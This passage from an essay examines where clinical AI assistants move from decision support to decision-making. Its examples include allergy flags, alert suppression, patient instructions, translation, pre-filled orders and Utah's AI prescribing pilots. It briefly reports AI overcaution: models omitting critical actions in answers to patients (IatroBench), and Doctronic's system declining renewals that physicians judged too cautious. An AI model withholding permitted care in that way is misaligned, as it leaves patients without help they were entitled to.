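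A useful warning also has to change what happens to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in which experts rated 918 of 1,000 outputs linked to the model's most serious alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But the trial found no evidence that having the model made clinicians more likely to use antibiotics correctly (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55). The wide interval allows for a real benefit or harm.

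None of these studies tested an allergy check on real patients at discharge, but together they suggest that current models are good at detecting problems and much less reliable at deciding how to resolve them.

### Four things an assistant could do about the allergy

To flag the conflict, the assistant reports that co-amoxiclav contains a penicillin, that the allergy field lists penicillin, and that a 2019 letter describes a course of amoxicillin without a reaction. A doctor can check this in a minute or two and still has to decide what to do. This is decision support by almost any definition, and the FDA lists allergy notifications among the functions that can qualify.

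The assistant then ranks the conflict's seriousness, adding that the risk is probably low. Clinicians already do this with scoring rules such as PEN-FAST, a short set of questions about the original reaction. Elkhalifa and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the patients PEN-FAST classed as low-risk reacted when they took penicillin under supervision, although it separated allergic from non-allergic patients only modestly well in a later Asian study. Clinicians can see how a rule like this reaches its result, and they should be able to see the reasoning behind a model's ranking too. When the original reaction is unknown, the most accurate ranking may be "cannot tell". Ranking is still decision support as long as the doctor sees the conflict and the evidence, whatever rank the conflict gets.

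**Proposing a replacement antibiotic.** Suppose the assistant replaces co-amoxiclav with doxycycline in the draft. The doctor may check that doxycycline suits pneumonia and sign. But the replacement only makes sense if the allergy is real, which the assistant has assumed and nobody has considered. Leaving the allergy label unquestioned can also harm patients, because those with a penicillin label tend to get second-choice antibiotics and have more gut infections with *Clostridioides difficile* and longer stays.

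Models are also weaker at this kind of task. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* tested GPT-4o on finding medicines that older patients could stop. The model was right about 83% of the medicines it classified as meeting no stopping criterion, but fewer than half of its recommendations to stop a drug were correct. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, clinicians found life-threatening recommendations in 16% to 57% of the regimens that four models proposed for intensive-care patients. Those models date from 2022 and 2023 and the cases were very difficult, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a model would choose one antibiotic today.

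An assistant can propose alternatives and still leave the decision open if it lists "keep co-amoxiclav, allergy doubtful" beside the replacements.

Removing the allergy label affects every later prescription, including those by doctors who will never see the 2019 letter. If the allergy is real, the next allergy check will not warn the prescriber. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025), about mistaken allergy entries, requires a clinical review before staff change a patient's allergy status. Elkhalifa and colleagues would let a model's summary alter an entry only if the summary links to the source record and a clinician signs off the change. That sign-off should be separate from the one for the discharge summary, because a doctor checking a page of text could easily approve the removal without noticing it.

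Leaving a wrong allergy label in place also does harm, but removing it is rarely urgent on the day of discharge. The assistant could draft a request, with the letter attached, for the GP or an allergy clinic to review the invented patient's label.

On this view, an assistant goes beyond decision support when its judgment about whether an allergy is real takes effect before a clinician has considered the question. This happens if the assistant removes the allergy label before a clinician reviews the evidence. It also happens if the assistant's draft offers a single replacement antibiotic and the doctor approves it without reconsidering the allergy, even though switching drugs looks more cautious than removing the label.

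### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate check produces mostly false flags if real conflicts are rare. As an illustration, suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are about to go home with a drug they are truly allergic to. Suppose also that the assistant has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning it flags 95% of the true conflicts, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves 90% of the other patients unflagged.

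| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True conflict | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No true conflict | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 117 | 883 | 1,000 |

The assistant finds 19 of the 20 drug-allergy conflicts (95%) and misses one. It also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 cases without a conflict (10%), so only 19 of its 117 flags, or 16%, are right. Raising the specificity to 99% would reduce the false flags to about ten, and about two-thirds of all flags would then be right.

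By the same arithmetic, a study's results may not carry over to a ward. In the NHS study, 94.5% of the flags were right, but about three-quarters of the patients had a medication problem, partly because the researchers selected many complicated cases. At the same sensitivity and specificity, about 11% of the flags would be right if only 20 in 1,000 patients had a true conflict.

False flags can also get doctors used to dismissing flags, including true ones. If doctors dismiss four of the 19 true flags, they miss four conflicts, compared with the one the assistant missed.

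If the invented patient is not allergic, her flag counts among the 98 false flags, even though the assistant has correctly found a contradiction in her record that someone ought to resolve. A count of false flags therefore overstates the wasted effort, at least when the flag comes with the evidence.

### What a silent screen suggests

In the example, only one of the 883 patients without a flag has a conflict. The chance of a conflict was one in 50 before the check, so a doctor is partly right to be reassured when no flag appears. But one in 883 is an average over all the records, and it doesn't apply to a patient whose only evidence of an allergy is in a letter that the software never retrieved.

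A blank space on the screen can mean that the assistant checked the allergies and found no conflict, had no allergy information, or failed to run. A doctor who would otherwise have asked the patient about allergies may take it to mean there is no conflict. If the assistant has missed one, the patient is then more likely to receive the drug than on a ward with no assistant.

NHS England describes how this happened with conventional software. Staff recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis and a rare liver disease, because some systems offer only penicillamine when someone types "penicill". An allergy check based on that entry would not flag a penicillin. A search of three years of incident data found 315 relevant reports, some about penicillin supplied at discharge. One nursing-home resident whose GP record listed an allergy to penicillamine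 died after taking a penicillin. A language model might have caught the error if another note named the right drug.

It would help here too if the assistant stated on every draft which records it had and had not searched, for example "allergy list and notes from this stay; no earlier letters".

### Whether the assistant may suppress flags

The argument for suppressing alerts is that doctors dismiss nearly all of the eleven alerts per patient, so the alerts protect hardly anyone and doctors get used to dismissing them. At the Alabama hospital, 70% of the alerts concerned a drug the patient had already received, and 52% concerned a drug the patient had received after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could potentially suppress 52–70% of its alerts safely. Hospitals already switch off some conventional alerts, so further suppression would not start from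 a complete set.

The main objection is that a past dose does not prove tolerance. The patient may have reacted without anyone recording it, or staff may have given the drug with precautions. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that prescribers may have overridden the earlier alerts out of habit. If so, the past doses reflect that habit as much as patients' tolerance.

A model's judgement also varies between runs. When Normand and colleagues ran their model repeatedly on the same patients, it flagged again in 96.4% of cases where it had flagged the first time. But where it had first raised no flag, it again raised none in only 62.9% of repeat runs. If such a model suppressed alerts, it would do so inconsistently, and, as with an omission from a summary, the reviewer would see nothing on the screen to correct.

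A fixed rule avoids some of these problems. A hospital could decide to silence an alert if the patient has taken the same drug since staff recorded the allergy and the notes mention no reaction. Pharmacists can examine the rule beforehand, and it gives the same result each time. The hospital makes the decision, and the assistant only finds the facts needed to apply the rule. If the model decides case by case which conflicts are unimportant, it is making decisions about those patients, because no clinician sees the conflicts it dismisses.

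The model's judgement is better used to make doubtful flags less prominent without hiding them. It could interrupt the doctor for a documented anaphylaxis and list the other flags beside the draft, and a pharmacist could check a weekly sample of the listed flags. Doctors may stop reading that list too, but the hospital would see from the sample what they were missing.

*HELIOT*'s rules call for no alert when a patient has tolerated the prescribed drug, so the invented patient would go home with co-amoxiclav and probably come to no harm this week. But her GP would receive a summary that lists a penicillin allergy and a penicillin without explaining either, and the allergy label would still be there the next time she needed an antibiotic.

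## Drafting instructions for a patient who cannot check them

A clinician who receives a summary or an allergy flag may notice that something looks odd, but a patient reads her discharge instructions at home, often alone, and acts on them the same day. If the instructions list two tablets where the doctor prescribed one, she has no record to compare them with, and the mistake looks like the rest of the advice. Some laws require a notice that software wrote the text, but she can't tell from it which line is wrong.

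The case for using an assistant here is still strong, because patients take in ordinary instructions badly. *Why We Need Patients and Community at the Center* cites emergency department research in which only 47% of patients correctly recalled spoken discharge advice and 58% recalled written advice. Plainer wording should help, but instructions for patients also have to be more specific than the notes clinicians write for each other, and somebody has to supply the missing detail.

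### Choices that plain language forces

Suppose the invented patient's plan includes "GP review soon". Another doctor can judge from the rest of the record whether that means three days or three weeks, but the patient can't. Good instructions therefore give a number of days, and the assistant needs a source for that number.

"Return if worse" is just as vague. A cough and tiredness can last for weeks after pneumonia, so she needs a list of the symptoms that mean she should go back to hospital. She may stay at home while her breathing gets worse if the list is too short, or spend a night in the emergency department with an ordinary cough if it is too long.

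Suppose also that the ward's note says "hold ibuprofen". In a hospital note, "hold" usually means pausing a drug, but a patient might think it means to keep taking it, so the assistant has to write "stop" or "pause" instead. She will still be taking apixaban after the pneumonia has cleared, so "stop, unless a doctor tells you otherwise" is the safer reading, but by writing it the assistant would still be choosing between two readings of the note.

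People also add information when they write for lay readers. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research summaries, reports a hallucination rate of 40.6% in plain-language texts by human experts, compared with 9.6% in scientific summaries by language models. These rates are a poor comparison of people with models because the two sets of texts differed. The researchers suspect that the experts added context to help their readers, which suggests that writing for lay readers is itself part of the problem.

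An assistant could leave some of these choices to the doctor. For example, it could leave the number blank in "See your GP within … days", and the doctor could fill it in within seconds.

### A faulty draft

Suppose the doctor has read the 2019 letter, decided to keep the co-amoxiclav, and written this plan:

> Co-amoxiclav one tablet three times a day, 3 more days (tolerated amoxicillin 2019). Continue apixaban. Hold ibuprofen. GP review soon. GP to arrange repeat chest scan for nodule, 3 months. Return if worse.

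The assistant turns it into eight lines for the patient:

1. You had a chest infection and are now well enough to go home.
2. Take one co-amoxiclav tablet three times a day until you feel better.
3. Keep taking your apixaban as before.
4. Do not take ibuprofen until you have finished your antibiotics.
5. If you are in pain, take paracetamol instead.
6. See your GP within the next month.
7. The hospital has booked a scan of your chest for 12 March.
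8. Come back to hospital if you have a high fever or cough up blood.

An instruction is new medical advice if it adds a decision about her care that no clinician made, or replaces one that a clinician did make. Lines 1 and 3 are fine.

| Line | What is wrong with it | New medical advice? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The doctor wanted three more days, and she may feel better tomorrow | Yes, it changes the length of treatment |
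| 4 | "Hold" has become a pause that ends by itself | Yes, it lets her restart ibuprofen while on apixaban |
| 5 | Probably nothing | Yes, no clinician had suggested a painkiller |
| 6 | "Soon" has become up to a month | Yes, it sets the deadline |
| 7 | Nobody has booked a scan | No, but she may wait for it and not ask her GP |
| 8 | It leaves out worsening breathlessness | Yes, it decides when she should seek help |

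Whether a line is wrong and whether it is new advice are separate questions. Line 5 is sensible, and a nurse looking for errors would rightly leave it in, but it is new advice because the assistant chose the painkiller. Line 7 is fabricated but gives no medical advice.

The draft also doesn't mention the allergy. The leaflet in the box will include a warning that people allergic to penicillin should not take the tablets. If she believes she is allergic, she may well stop taking them, which would undo a decision the doctor made with some care.

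### Readability, comprehension and safety

Studies of real drafts have found similar errors, but many measured only how easy the text was to read. The Flesch score, a common measure of readability, depends only on the length of words and sentences, as *What's Going On With Me* points out, so "take one tablet" and "take two tablets" get the same score.

The first studies to look at safety as well came out in 2024. Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 50 discharge summaries from a New York hospital group (*Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, 2024). The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338, and the reading level fell from US eleventh grade to sixth grade. Two junior doctors reviewed each rewritten summary. They gave the top rating for accuracy in 54 of the 100 reviews and reported a possible safety risk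 in 18.

Of the 46 reviews that found an inaccuracy, 24 concerned omissions and only four concerned fabrications. The researchers worried less about the omissions because patients can also see the original summary. But a patient who needs text at a sixth-grade reading level is unlikely to find the missing fact in an original written at an eleventh-grade level.

Stanceski, Zhong and colleagues, in *The quality and safety of using generative AI*, tested the older GPT-3.5 on 100 summaries from a Boston hospital. Reviewers with medical or pharmacy training found safety problems caused by the model in 18 of its drafts. One draft doubled a patient's dose of carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. Only three drafts added a medicine to the original instructions, but 42 added a follow-up action and half left out at least one. This count of 42 is probably the closest anyone has come to counting new medical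 advice, though the reviewers agreed only moderately on what was new (kappa 0.57).

Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, tested whether people understood discharge summaries better after GPT-4 had put them into plain language. Each participant received four standardised summaries, two in the original wording and two in plain language. According to 2 Minute Medicine, 553 of 1,039 participants finished, and they scored 1.2 points higher on multiple-choice questions with the plain versions (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.26).

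Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds March 28, 2025* (2025), a summary of the researchers' own talk, reports that tested understanding rose by 6.1%, readers' confidence rose by 45%, and reading time fell by half. The scales differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but confidence seems to have grown much more than understanding. Greater confidence is welcome if the text is right, but it also makes a reader less likely to ring the ward when the text is wrong.

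*Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension* (Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 trained patient actors in Germany. Each read a standard letter and GPT-4's version, in random order, and explained the main points in their own words. They missed 24.3% of the points with GPT-4's version and 34.8% with the standard letter. The share of points about medicines that they explained fully was 66.9% with GPT-4's version and 50.8% with the standard letter. The gains were modest for points about preventing complications, which include recognising warning signs.

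GPT-4 had left five of the 72 points out of its letters, and the researchers excluded these from the comparison. That is reasonable in a test of comprehension, but it means the result does not measure what patients lose when the model omits something.

Readability scores can also miss real improvements. Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, compared two versions of an invented letter in Turin. Among 341 adults recruited online, the median comprehension score was 4 out of 5 with GPT-4's version and 2 with the original, although an Italian readability index hardly differed between them. Readers of GPT-4's version were no better at finding the date of the follow-up appointment.

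The gain also depends on the text the model replaces. *No overall differences in breast cancer patients' perception and comprehension* (2026) compared ChatGPT's summaries of medical research with plain-language summaries written by people. The 133 patients understood both about equally well. A trial in paediatric emergency care found no gain in families' understanding either.

In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) a Mistral model on about 28,700 pairs of discharge summaries and patient instructions. They did this twice, once with a 21-word prompt and once with a 587-word prompt that described what good instructions contain. Two doctors then rated 40 drafts from each version.

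With the short prompt, the doctors rated 34 of the 40 drafts "not safe at all" and three safe. With the long prompt, they rated two unsafe, 22 safe after minor changes, and 16 safe as written. An automatic score of how closely the drafts matched the meaning of doctors' own instructions rose only from 79% to 87%, so a hospital that relied on such scores could badly misjudge how safe its drafts were.

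Even the better version made errors that a patient could not detect. In one case, a doctor had replaced atenolol with metoprolol, but the draft mentioned metoprolol without telling the patient to stop atenolol. A patient who still had atenolol at home might take both drugs, which each slow the heart. Another draft told a patient with vertigo to take Valium, a sedative, as needed. The researchers counted this as a hallucination because the doctor's instructions didn't mention Valium. Their definition didn't consider the full summary, so the model may have found the drug there and wrongly carried it over to the home instructions.

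Newer comparisons are more favourable. Awesome Capital's *AI Beats Physicians After-Visit Summaries for Hospital Patients* (2026), a repost of a Medscape report, describes a study by Milla Kviatkovsky of UC San Diego Health. Five doctors rated after-visit summaries for 50 patients without knowing whether each summary was written by a physician, Microsoft Copilot (running GPT-4), or a small version of Google's Gemma model.

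| | Physicians | Copilot | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 66.1% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| Actionability (how clearly the text tells patients what to do) | 56.7% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Rated as having no increased potential for harm | 80% | 96% | 90% |

Both models worked from a physician's written account of the stay, so they had little chance to miss a nodule in a long record. Doctors also did all the rating, although Kviatkovsky is now repeating the study with patients. Gemma is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so its result matters for hospitals that don't want to send patient data to an outside company.

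A Stony Brook study reported in November 2026 tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on 60 longer hospital stays. Spangler (2026), in *Study*, reports that physicians preferred the AI's summaries 95% of the time and found fewer clinically relevant omissions in them, with no significant difference in potential harm. However, these discharge summaries were written for clinicians. The reviewers thought they were easier to explain to patients, but that doesn't show that patients could understand them on their own.

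*AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026), which discusses a Madrid study, reports that oversimplification, hallucinations and incoherence remain problems.

### Readers with limited literacy

People who understand the least seem to benefit most from plain language. In Kumar's study, the gains were larger for Black and Hispanic participants and for people with less health knowledge. In the Turin study, the median score rose from 1 to 3.5 among people without a healthcare background and from 3 to 4 among people with one.

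But the studies under-represent these readers. Those who dropped out of Kumar's study were disproportionately Black and less educated, and the team had recruited through an online patient portal. Of the German actors whose education is known, 63% had a university degree. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* describes an Italian study that should be more informative. The researchers plan to enrol 200 heart and kidney patients, adapt the text to each one's health literacy, and have clinicians validate it.

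Simulated readers are a poor substitute for real ones when testing discharge summaries. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* compared four models with 99 members of the public, and all four models overestimated how easily people find information in a summary.

### Who reads the text first

The assistant has only made a suggestion if a nurse checks the faulty draft before the patient sees it, because the nurse can correct line 4. If the draft goes straight to the patient, the assistant's choice takes effect as soon as the patient acts on it, so the assistant has made a medical decision. American law treats software that advises patients directly as a medical device.

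The nurse's check has to cover the words that the patient actually reads, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

### A translation the clinician cannot read

A doctor may carefully approve the English instructions and then have software translate them into Somali. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) had professional translators compare AI and human translations of 34 real sets of instructions from a Seattle children's hospital. The translators did not know which translations were AI-generated. The table shows the share of translations with at least one error that could affect care.

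| Language | AI | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Vietnamese | 82.4% | 38.2% |
| Chinese | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Somali | 97.1% | 32.4% |

The difference for Spanish was not statistically significant. The study's scoring guide gives examples of translation errors, including a feeding tube translated as a "test tube" and an asthma plan that left out the line about taking medicines. The hospital had chosen specialised translation software because it feared a language model would hallucinate, so the figures do not apply directly to a language-model assistant.

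Language models may do better. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, ChatGPT-4 produced no harmful translations into Albanian, Portuguese or Vietnamese, while Copilot and Google Translate both did, though most differences in overall performance were not significant. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a small pilot, found Claude Sonnet's translations clinically acceptable. Good results in Spanish are weak evidence of accuracy in less common languages. An older study, *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, found 94% accuracy for Spanish but 55% for Armenian.

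The doctor's approval covers only the English text. If nobody who reads Somali checks the translation, the software has determined what the patient will be told. A qualified translator can check the translation against the English, and Martos and colleagues note that American law requires human review of machine translation when accuracy is essential. But professional translation often takes several days, and a patient who goes home with English instructions she can't read is not safe either. A quick check of a machine translation may be enough for Spanish, but a translator may have to redo a Somali one from scratch.

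### A chatbot for questions about approved instructions

Suppose a nurse has approved the invented patient's instructions and the hospital gives the patient a chatbot to ask about them. She types that she gets breathless on the stairs. If the chatbot repeats the instructions' line about breathlessness and gives her the ward's number, it has passed on what the nurse approved. If it tells her that some breathlessness is normal after pneumonia, it has assessed a new symptom, and no clinician has checked the answer. That answer may be true in general, but it could lead her to stay at home when she should be in hospital.

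Answers can also depend on how she words a question. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested a model on the same questions about patients' records in two wordings. In 38 of 1,664 pairs (2.3%), one answer was right and the other wrong.

A chatbot can also be too cautious. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) gave six models matched questions, some from a patient and some from a doctor. Where safety training conflicted with clinical need, the models' answers to patients included critical actions less often than their answers to doctors, by 13.1 percentage points. Gringras designed the cases to create that conflict, so the gap is probably smaller for everyday questions about discharge.

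The hospital can limit the chatbot to the text the nurse approved and have it refer all other questions to a person. That makes it less useful, especially at night when nobody on the ward has time to talk. A chatbot that answers freely may still be worth having, but the hospital should evaluate it as a source of medical advice.

### Text regenerated after approval

A patient portal might regenerate the instructions each time the patient opens them, or shorten them to fit her phone. The content can change from one run to the next, as with the repeated summaries at Mount Sinai. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) reports a test in which three models each wrote 120 exercise prescriptions. GPT-4.1 left out the warnings in seven, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three and Gemini 2.5 Flash in one.

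These are low rates, and the models included contraindications every time. But a nurse's approval of a version with a warning does not extend to a version that omits it, and the patient cannot tell that a warning is missing. The hospital can easily prevent this by storing the approved text, showing the patient exactly that text, and having a clinician review any new version before the patient sees it.

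## Recommending, pre-selecting and acting

The assistant described so far only produces text for people to read. If the hospital connects it to the ordering system, it can also prepare or send prescriptions. A treatment may then go ahead without the doctor choosing it, as long as the doctor doesn't stop it.

### One antibiotic, six degrees of delegation

Suppose the doctor has not yet decided which antibiotic the hypothetical patient should take home. The table below lists what the hospital could let the assistant do. The right-hand column shows what the doctor must still do for the choice to be the doctor's own.

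| The assistant | The doctor still has to |
|---|---|
| Lists co-amoxiclav, doxycycline and clarithromycin | Notice what the list leaves out, then choose |
| Ranks them, with doxycycline first | Find out what the ranking rests on |
| Names only doxycycline | Think of the alternatives unaided and compare them |
| Pre-fills an order for seven days of doxycycline | Do the same, and check each field as if it were blank |
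| Sends that order at 2 p.m. unless someone objects | Do all this before 2 p.m., and have the power to stop the order |
| Sends the order at once | Nothing, because the choice has already taken effect |

Even the plain list narrows the decision, because it leaves out the option of stopping antibiotics. Stopping may be right if she has already had enough days of treatment in hospital. The list also has fewer real options than it seems to, because clarithromycin can raise the level of apixaban in her blood.

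Ranking doxycycline first makes sense only if the penicillin allergy is real. Showing that reason beside the ranking lets the doctor assess and reject it, which is not possible when the assistant shows only the ranking. American law treats a single named drug differently from a list, but the practical difficulty with a single drug is that the doctor has to think of the alternatives. Having the doctor enter a choice before the assistant shows its own would expose disagreements, though it would also take up some of the time the assistant was meant to save.

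When an order goes out unless someone objects, it is also unclear whether a doctor who stayed silent agreed with the order or had not seen it. The hospital could require a click to confirm that somebody has looked, but then the order would again be waiting for approval and the assistant would be back to pre-filling.

Clinicians can still make the choice under full automation if the software only applies a rule that the hospital's pharmacists wrote, as allergy alerts do. If a language model weighs the allergy entry against the 2019 letter and sends the order, no clinician has chosen the drug. A pharmacist can review the order the next morning, but the patient may have taken the first tablets by then.

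### How much a pre-filled order changes

Pre-filling an order goes further than naming a drug. The doctor can still change everything, but accepting the order takes one click and changing it takes several. Studies of ordinary ordering software show that this difference affects what doctors order.

*Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System–Wide Redesign of Default Options* (Patel, Day and colleagues, 2016) reports on a change to the ordering system at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics. The system began to send the generic version of a drug unless the prescriber ticked a box asking for the brand. The share of prescriptions for generics rose from about 75% to 98%, although prescribers had the same drugs available before and after.

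Prescribed quantities also shift with the default. *Association of Lowering Default Pill Counts in Electronic Medical Record Systems With Postoperative Opioid Prescribing* (Chiu, Jean and colleagues, 2018) examined a hospital group that cut the pre-filled number of opioid pills after surgery from 30 to 12. The median prescription fell from 30 pills to 20. Both studies compared one period with another, so something else could have changed at the same time, although a jump as large and sudden as the one in generics is hard to explain without the change in default.

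A randomised study found a weaker effect. In *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns of Opioid Prescribing in Emergency Departments* (2020), Montoy and colleagues randomly set the pre-filled quantity to 5, 10 or 15 tablets or left it blank. Each extra tablet in the default added about 0.19 tablets to the average prescription.

Prescribers probably keep defaults when they have no strong view. Few doctors care whether a pharmacy supplies the brand or the generic, but more have an opinion about how many opioid tablets a patient needs. The hypothetical patient's doctor will probably notice if the order names the wrong antibiotic, but the default is more likely to influence the number of days. A doctor who had three more days in mind may well leave the order at seven if that number is already filled in.

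These defaults were also the same for every patient. An assistant's pre-filled order draws on the patient's own record, so it looks like advice about her, and doctors might follow it more readily than a standard quantity. This is a guess, but a hospital could test it cheaply by leaving the field blank for a random half of patients.

### Readiness, destination and paid days

The same scale applies to whether she is ready to leave. An assistant could list what is still delaying her discharge, such as her oxygen level or an unfinished physiotherapy assessment. It could rank the ward's patients by how soon they are likely to leave, which affects whom the doctors see first. Or it could put "home today" beside her name on the ward's bed board.

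That last entry works like a pre-filled order, but it gets harder to change as the day goes on. Staff book transport, the patient's daughter takes the afternoon off, and the emergency department assigns the bed to someone else. A nurse who thinks the patient looks worse can say so at nine in the morning, but by three has to undo several other people's arrangements. The prediction remains a suggestion only if a clinician assesses the patient before anyone acts on it.

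Where a patient goes after discharge is harder to delegate than a purely clinical choice, because it also depends on what she wants. She might go home alone, go home with paid carers, or spend some weeks in a rehabilitation unit. A model can estimate her chance of readmission for each option, but she may accept a greater risk of falling in order to be at home. If an assistant pre-selects the rehabilitation unit, a doctor may approve it without anyone having asked her.

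In the United States, another decision is how many days of rehabilitation or nursing the patient's insurer will pay for. The person deciding may never meet her, and a prediction can strongly influence the decision.

### The nH Predict dispute

nH Predict is an algorithm from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. It is not a language model. As Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, explains, it compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need.

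Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that the company let the algorithm's prediction override the judgement of patients' doctors, although it knew that about 90% of appeals against such denials succeeded and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

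When the case began, UnitedHealth said that the tool does not make coverage decisions. The company said the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but it let the contract claims proceed. Those claims are based on the insurer's plan documents, in which it told members that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The plaintiffs had forced the company to hand over internal information by late September 2026, according to Potter, but the central allegation remains unproven.

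The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because, if two patients in every thousand appeal, they are probably the ones with the best cases. Their success shows little about the other 998. The low appeal rate doesn't show that the insurer's denials were right either, since a 91-year-old with a broken leg would find it hard to appeal.

Potter, whose newsletter is critical of insurers, cites internal naviHealth documents that set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an average, an employee could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Formally, nH Predict produces a single number and a person decides. If the target worked as described, that person had little practical freedom to disagree,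 and the prediction in effect determined the length of stay.

A hospital could also unintentionally pressure its doctors to agree. If managers count how often each doctor departs from the assistant's discharge date and ask for explanations, agreeing becomes easier, even when the doctor thinks the date is wrong.

### Software with permission to decide

Utah openly allows software to move from recommending towards acting. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules for one company. The state's first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls this the first state programme that lets an AI system "legally participate in medical decision-making" for renewals.

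Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that patients using Doctronic's prescription-renewal system pick one of about 190 medicines, answer some questions and pay $4. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and refers a case to a clinician when its rules require it. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that clinicians will still check random samples. The software may not start a medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled drug.

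In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found that this was still the case seven months after the pilot began, so the software had been pre-filling orders for a physician to approve.

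In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Counting second opinions, at least one physician agreed with 97%, but this measure is lenient because it counts a case as agreement even if one of two physicians objected. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it too cautious 31% of the time. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of the company, said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the agreement rates would then apply only to the earlier, more cautious version.

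Figures up to September are less favorable. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, and both reviewing physicians disagreed with it on safety grounds in 13 cases. The company reports no adverse events. But when a physician checks each renewal before the pharmacy receives it, the absence of harm is partly due to the physician, so it is weak evidence of how safe the software would be alone.

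The second kind of pilot goes further because the software starts a treatment. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering new acne prescriptions to adults in Utah. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives stricter terms, under which two physicians must approve each early prescription. The software must also agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss none of its compulsory exclusions before it can move to the next stage.

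Those exclusions cover anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne. For everyone else, the software can choose only creams and other skin treatments. It uses facial images and structured answers to select from preapproved treatment pathways, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the same article, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out that a state can waive only its own rules, which leaves open whether the product is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

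### The case for letting software decide

The argument for going beyond pilots like these has three premises:

1. On some defined task, patients do better when software decides than when clinicians do.
2. Having a clinician approve each of the software's decisions adds nothing, or makes the results worse.
3. A health service should use whichever arrangement is better for patients.

If all three hold, the software should decide that task without case-by-case approval, because requiring a signature would harm some patients' health for the sake of appearances.

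The first premise is more plausible than it may seem, because the alternative is often poor. In its proposal, which is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Software doesn't have to be excellent to improve on a cursory review, or on a month without blood pressure tablets.

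Software that is better than no care may still be no better than a clinician, and most of the evidence measures only how often the two agree. The proposal cites a study of 500 telehealth consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Matching clinicians can show that software is about as good as they are, but not that it is better, because every disagreement counts against the software even when the clinician was wrong. Imperial's doctors preferred AI drafts to clinicians' own summaries, but they were judging documents, not treatment choices. About three months into the renewal pilot, Utah's office said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had left most outcome measures for later phases.

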